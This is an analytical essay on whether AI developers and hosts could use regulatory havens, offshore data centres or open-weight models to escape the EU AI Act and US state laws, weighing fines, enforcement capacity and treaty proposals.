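A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there, although many open-source models are exempt. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documents and answers officials' questions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that developers have opportunities for regulatory arbitrage despite this duty. The representative gives officials a contact in the EU but probably few assets to seize, because the fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the developer.

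As with the copyright duty, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Three per cent is the higher amount for any developer with turnover above €500 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide sales, a developer that made only 2 per cent of its sales in Europe could be fined more than its yearly European revenue. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or for refusing to let officials test a model.

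### What the EU enforces in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the act's rules and added new bans. The later dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
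| Duties to label AI-generated content and to tell people they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026, with four more months for some older systems |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys | 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 |

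The Bermudian firm that ranks job applicants therefore has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it. But since August the Commission has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, test their models and order them to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

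The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how they affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its questions with tests of models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

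The EU may not have enough staff to do this often. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, are behind schedule. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

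### California and New York

The safety law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is based or where it trains its models. A California court could hear a case against a Bermudian developer only if the developer had some connection with the state, but regular sales to Californians would probably be enough.

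Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it covers a developer in San Francisco or Bermuda that offers its model to New Yorkers.

The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. Avoiding such fines would hardly justify the cost of moving, and a developer that moved could still be fined unless it also gave up its customers in both states.

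### When companies comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes the contest between governments and technology companies as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate what companies do on its territory. Each company then complies, leaves the market or evades the rules by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the first country. The government can then accept the evasion or extend its law to cover what the company does abroad.

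A company's choice depends on the profit it makes in the market, the cost of complying and the cost of evading, including any penalties it expects. It will comply or evade, whichever costs less, but will leave the market if both cost more than the profit it makes there.

The game can therefore end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or because stopping evasion would cost more than it is worth.
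- Companies comply, because evasion is expensive or because they expect the government to extend its law.
- Some companies comply and others evade, because the government cannot stop all the evasion at a reasonable cost.
- Companies leave, because they cannot profitably comply and do not expect evasion to work.

Google Books successfully evaded European copyright law. Google scanned books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and then offered the search service to Europeans. Scanning them in Europe would have been legally risky, but that law did not apply to the scanning in the United States, and it generally does not apply to AI training abroad either.

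An American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in a European data centre to the FBI. Congress responded in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad.

Evasion seems relatively rare, according to Lancieri and colleagues, partly because companies know that governments can respond like this. With the AI Act, the EU extended its rules abroad without waiting for companies to evade a local law.

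Most laws still apply only within a country's borders. If many countries extended their laws abroad, companies would have to make different versions of a product or follow the strictest rules everywhere. Apple did the latter when it put the EU's required charging socket on new iPhones worldwide. Companies can also encourage lighter rules by sharing their gains with a host country, as technology companies did when they brought well-paid jobs to Ireland.

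Lancieri and colleagues predict a patchwork of national AI rules, with occasional cooperation among allies. They do not expect one set of rules to spread worldwide, because governments see AI as too important to let another country decide how to regulate it. A patchwork would limit the exemptions a haven could offer. A developer in Bermuda might have to meet German rules for German customers and Indian rules for Indian ones, and Bermuda could not exempt it from either.

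### What a large developer would lose by leaving Europe

The game includes no figures for these choices, but a hypothetical developer can illustrate them. It has $50 billion in annual revenue, $10 billion of it from the EU. It keeps $4 billion of that EU revenue after paying for the chips, power and staff that serve European customers, and complying with the AI Act costs it $300 million a year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models is 3 per cent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion.

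| What the developer does | What it keeps from a year of European sales |
|---|---|
| Complies | $3.7 billion |
| Breaks the rules and escapes punishment | $4 billion |
| Breaks the rules and pays the maximum fine | $2.5 billion |
| Breaks the rules and loses access to the market | Nothing |
| Leaves | Nothing |

The developer would benefit from leaving Europe only if compliance cost more than $4 billion a year. It would be better off staying even if it paid the maximum fine every year.

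Breaking the rules saves the developer $300 million, so it pays only if the chance of a maximum fine is below one in five. Losing access to the market is a bigger threat than the fine. A 5 per cent chance of losing a year's access would cost the developer another $200 million on average, and breaking the rules would then pay only if the chance of a maximum fine were below one in 15.

Moving to Bermuda would not change these amounts. It might make the fine harder to collect, but a developer with such large European sales would probably have money within reach of European courts. For example, if its customers paid their bills a month late, they would owe it more than $800 million at any given time. A court could order them to pay some of that to the Commission instead.

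The $300 million figure is the least certain. Lawyers and paperwork for a developer of this size might cost much less, but a rule that delayed every new model by several months could cost far more. Developers can then withhold one product and keep selling the rest, as Meta did with its multimodal models. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing competition law rather than AI rules, and released many of them the following spring.

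An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a foundation based in Riyadh, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed product launches, and a third had removed features to comply with regulations. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it cannot explain all of these delays and removals. Still, the answers suggest that companies often respond to strict rules by offering less or launching later rather than by leaving the market or moving to a haven.

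### Clearview AI's European fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. It sells police forces a service that searches these photographs for matches to a picture of a stranger. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking European privacy law. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Together these fines come to almost €96 million.

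Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, so the regulators have little to seize and no sales to block. American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines. By October 2025 there was no public sign that Clearview had paid any of the fines against it. That month the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who might then risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. American prosecutors had put similar pressure on the people who ran offshore gambling sites.

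Clearview has also spent more than four years disputing a British fine of about £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator had no power to impose it. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which held a three-day hearing in October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026).

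British privacy law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also argues that the law does not cover its work for foreign governments. The campaign group Privacy International replies that only the governments themselves can claim that exemption. If the regulator wins, it will still need a way to collect the fine.

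Google is much easier to fine than Clearview. Ireland's data regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). Google has its European headquarters in Dublin and sells advertising across the EU, so it has property and revenue there to protect. Clearview's connection with Europe is the people in its photographs, and it can keep their pictures without earning anything from European customers.

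An AI developer in a haven could be in Clearview's position if it harmed Europeans but sold only to clients elsewhere. For example, it might make fake videos of German politicians for a foreign government. European officials could declare this illegal, but they could not threaten to shut the developer out of a market it did not use.

### Users who get round a block

Governments can order internet providers to block a foreign service, such as a banned gambling site. Lancieri and colleagues use online gambling to show that this is hard, because effective blocking may require more central control over internet access than a government wants.

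Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how quickly users adapt. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, analyses the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, showed that Italians also made more use of tools for getting round blocks, even though OpenAI was cooperating with the regulator.

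Businesses are less likely to use such tools. A bank needs a contract, an invoice and someone to call when the system fails, and its own regulator may ask which software it uses. If businesses provided three quarters of the hypothetical developer's European sales, losing those customers would cost it $7.5 billion, even if every individual subscriber got past the block.

### Deployers, app stores and payment companies

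The AI Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI in their work, and to companies that import or distribute AI systems. If a hospital in Hamburg buys a diagnostic system from a developer in Bermuda, German officials can inspect and fine the hospital, which cannot easily move abroad, even if the developer ignores them.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, add that a country can punish a local company without the help of foreign courts, and that competitors that have paid to follow the rules have an incentive to report it. Few countries can enforce their laws against large developers abroad, so Hacker and colleagues suggest that the rest work together on international technical standards. They also accept that the companies using a model cannot prevent every danger it poses. The Hamburg hospital, for instance, could check the model's diagnoses but not whether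 the developer protects the weights from theft.

Officials can also pressure the companies that connect a developer with its users. The EU's ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach people through their services. An app's maker might be an anonymous company in a haven, but Google, Apple and Meta have offices and large revenues in Europe.

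Payment companies are in a similar position, as Antigua's casinos discovered. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, lost card payments because its processor objected to its sexually explicit content. The processor made that decision itself, but a law could require the same thing. Civitai stayed online and switched to other kinds of payment, including cryptocurrency. A developer that needed billions of dollars a year from European businesses would find that switch much harder.

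## What could still move: small models, copied weights, ships and satellites

A frontier developer needs a huge site to train its models, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. Some developers also publish their models' weights. An operator in a small country could download these weights and sell access to the model without training anything, which is probably the strongest case for an AI haven.

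### Hosting an open model on an island

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had used up its computing capacity. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could run the model on their own chips.

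K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs substantial hardware to serve many users, according to *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026). If each weight is stored in four bits, a common way to save memory, one copy is 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model alone takes 18 chips.

Suppose 100,000 people use K3 through a company in the Cayman Islands. Each makes ten requests a day, and the model generates 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per request, including its reasoning. That is 2 billion tokens a day, or about 23,000 a second on average and perhaps 70,000 a second at busy times. If one H100 chip generates 500 tokens a second across all the users it serves, the company needs 140 chips to meet peak demand. Buying 200 would give it spare capacity to process the users' requests and cover breakdowns.

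The table assumes that each chip costs $30,000 and uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Daily users | H100s | Power | Share of the Cayman Islands' peak demand | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.4 MW | 0.3% | $6 million |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 4 MW | 3% | $60 million |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 40 MW | 31% | $600 million |

Unlike Colossus 2, the smallest service in the table would hardly strain the islands' grid. It would use about 1 per cent of peak demand even if these assumptions were too low by a factor of three. But an AI agent that works all day for one person might write 100 times as much as a chatbot does. A service that ran such an agent for each of 100,000 users would need 20,000 chips.

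It would also be hard to keep so few chips out of a small country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The chips for the smallest service would cost one five-hundredth of that.

The operator would have a choice of models. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares three open models using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 45, K3 scored 44, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 39. Muse Spark Open cost $0.84 per task, against about $2 for each of the others. None of the three developers needed a haven to publish its model.

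### How much cheaper hosting could become

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. If the Cayman company's costs fell 13-fold in a year, its 200 chips could then serve 1.3 million people at the same quality.

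The company should probably expect slower progress than that. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Open models trail the best closed ones, so their hosts mostly sell older abilities.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds that the prices AI companies charge fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year after adjusting for quality. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. Both results can be right, because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many buyers want better work and pay for the extra reasoning. The Cayman company would benefit from the faster fall only if its customers were content with last year's quality.

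Falling costs also help a haven's competitors. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, because the developers' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A law firm in Chicago could buy good, cheap AI from a company it can sue, and would have little reason to send its documents to an island. A haven would be left mostly with customers that established developers turn away.

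### Customers with no lawful market

Some of those customers would be fraudsters, or companies that run covert influence campaigns for foreign governments. They have no lawful market to lose, like Clearview AI in Europe. Blocking payments might not work either, because a government that orders an influence campaign can pay the supplier directly. Most of the victims would live outside the host country.

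But these customers may not need a haven. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A fraudster can run one at home, with no supplier to refuse service or report them to the police. An AI haven could therefore have difficulty finding customers, as HavenCo did.

A haven could still offer a more capable model than a home computer can run, and police who ignore requests from abroad. Because fraud is a crime almost everywhere, the host would have to leave its own criminal law unenforced, not just adopt lighter AI rules. The Cayman Islands would be foolish to risk their financial industry for a share of a business with $6 million of chips. A government with less to lose might accept, especially if the fees went to a few officials, but foreign pressure could end the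 business, as it ended Nauru's shell banks.

Stolen weights would be worth more to such a host than open ones. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company in September 2024 had security likely to stop cybercrime gangs or disloyal insiders. If a frontier model is about as large as K3, a thief could run a stolen copy on a few hundred chips. The developer could not recall the copy, but the thief's advantage might last only until open models caught up. The US government would have a strong reason to pursue the thief and the host, since it has already been willing to restrict foreigners' lawful use of such models.

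### Firms run by AI agents

Most firms cannot move freely because their managers, offices and shareholders are in particular places, and because they need to do business in large countries. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI agents will weaken the first constraint. If agents do most of a firm's work, the firm can move that work between data centres and choose locations with favourable regulation, cheap electricity and enough computing power.

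This could suit a small country with few skilled workers. The 200 chips in the Cayman example can generate 100,000 tokens a second, enough to run 2,000 agents around the clock at 50 tokens a second each. With a tenth of their peak electricity supply and about $200 million of chips, the islands could run about 65,000 agents, roughly as many as they have human workers. A lack of local engineers and accountants would then matter much less than it does now.

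Agents cannot yet replace most employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 researchers tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on their own organisation's work, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. But the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so firms that rely on agents may not be short of computing power for long.

No major legal system lets software own a company or hold a bank account in its own name, so a firm run by agents would still need people or other companies to do both. A court could order those people to hand over the profits or shut the firm down. If the agents ran on a closed American model, its developer could cut them off, perhaps on the government's orders. An open model would avoid that risk, but the firm would still have to follow the rules of its customers' countries.

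Experimental science would also be hard to move. Agents could design an experiment anywhere, but someone has to carry it out, and Inference Magazine notes that existing universities have the equipment and practical knowledge. Firms that sell purely digital work, such as software or bookkeeping, could move most easily.

Hosts might not earn much from them, because a firm that can leave in an afternoon has as little reason to pay high fees as a shipowner who registers in Panama. A host would do better if it also owned the data centre or had unusually cheap power.

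### Data centres at sea

A ship carrying a data centre could in principle change its flag as easily as any other ship. More than 200 nautical miles from shore, it would be mainly under the law of its flag state.

Closer to land, the coastal state has more power. Its laws apply in its territorial waters, up to 12 nautical miles from shore. From there out to 200 miles, it has exclusive rights to regulate energy production from water, currents and wind, and to authorise artificial structures for economic purposes. A vessel that used waves to power its chips 100 miles off Oregon might need American permission, even if it flew Panama's flag.

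Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, is preparing to launch a vessel that runs AI chips on wave power and sends data by satellite. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reports that the vessel, Ocean 3, will generate about 30 kilowatts. That would power 15 of the H100s in the Cayman example, too few to hold one copy of K3. The company's first commercial vessel, planned for 2027, should generate about 200 kilowatts. Matching the electricity supply for Colossus 2's computers would take more than 6,000 of these commercial vessels.

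Ocean 3 reportedly needs no permit because it drifts freely. It may not need the permits American law now requires for anchored structures, but the law of the sea would let the United States regulate the vessel's energy production within 200 miles of its coast. American courts can reach Panthalassa's managers and investors in any case, and the company may need an export licence for its chips.

TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes several similar projects. The Scottish company Mocean wants to group floating units into clusters of up to 100 megawatts, but its trial unit generated only about 10 kilowatts. Salt water, storms and marine growth could damage the equipment, and a cable to shore can use up a project's budget. The developers mainly want to avoid crowded power grids and local opposition to data centres, rather than to escape AI laws.

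The larger designs stay close to land. *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* (James, 2026) describes a planned 50-megawatt floating data centre that could run on liquefied natural gas. The shipowner would pay for it and find a site. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 200 megawatts for other designs. According to *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (MarineLink, 2026), a Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK plans to moor its data centres at port quays because access, communications and independent power are still hard to provide farther out.

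A foreign flag would do little to protect a data centre moored in port, because the local government could board it or cut its power. But unlike a data centre on land, it could be towed to another country if the host raised taxes or broke a promise. Large floating data centres could therefore make investors more willing to try a small or unreliable host, as long as the government let the barge leave.

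### Data centres in orbit

Satellites are harder to re-register than ships. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. Only a "launching state" can register a satellite, which means a country that launched it, arranged the launch or provided the launch site. Panama therefore could not simply sell its registration to the owner of an American satellite already in orbit.

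A launching state must also pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, so a small host would take on a risk that Liberia never faced with its tankers. If the satellite were launched from Florida, the United States would share that liability and have a reason to keep supervising the satellite.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the largest plan. It applied on 30 January for up to one million data-centre satellites, according to a notice from the US communications regulator (FCC, 2026). The regulator approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November.

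According to *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026), SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all one million by 2040, and the licence lapses if it misses a deadline. SpaceX also needs approval for a final debris plan before it can use orbits above 600 kilometres. Musk hopes to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027. Amazon, which also has a satellite business, called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, and the start-up Starcloud has raised $250 million.

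These projects depend on the United States at least as much as a data centre in Memphis does. SpaceX needs American approval for its satellites. Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that Nvidia has redesigned its AI hardware for SpaceX's satellites. Very few countries could launch so many satellites. Worn-out satellites also need replacing, so a government that controls chips or launches can apply pressure again with each new batch.

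Customers need a link to the ground as well. A country can refuse to license ground stations and user terminals on its territory, or order local internet companies not to carry the service. Starmind will send most of its traffic through other satellites, including SpaceX's Starlink network, but the data must still reach the ground somewhere. Putting a data centre in orbit might avoid a shortage of land or electricity, but it would do little to put the operator beyond the reach of the law.

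### What treaties would do about outsiders

Belfield proposes an agreement to keep the most advanced AI chips from countries that do not meet common safety standards. Chip-making countries would have little reason to supply a "compute haven", which he compares to a tax haven, if it undercut their own rules. Any chips a haven stockpiled would soon be out of date.

The Cayman company could probably survive under this agreement, which restricts only large quantities of the newest chips. A company that hosts open models can manage with a few hundred older ones. Belfield also accepts that a ban would encourage smuggling and research into methods that need less computing power. Countries such as the Emirates might resent being shut out.

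The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, would go much further. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

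Countries outside the coalition would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger measures to disrupt the work. The Cayman company would have to admit inspectors or shrink to 16 H100s. If it admitted inspectors, it could probably keep running K3, because the proposal is meant to let people keep using existing models.

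*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two other proposals with similar limits, which would reserve training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ calculations for an international laboratory. *Taking control* (2023) points out that officials would have to update such limits as developers learned to build better models with the same computing power.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴. After a year and a half of progress at that rate, the same chips could, in one year, train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today. To offset three years of progress, the coalition would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to less than one. That is why Scher and colleagues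 also want to restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

More efficient training methods would weaken Belfield's agreement less if its only purpose were to keep havens away from the frontier, because members could use the same methods on far more chips and stay ahead. But this lead matters little once a particular ability becomes dangerous. An outsider could eventually train a model with that ability on hardware it already owned, and a ban on chips would only have delayed this.
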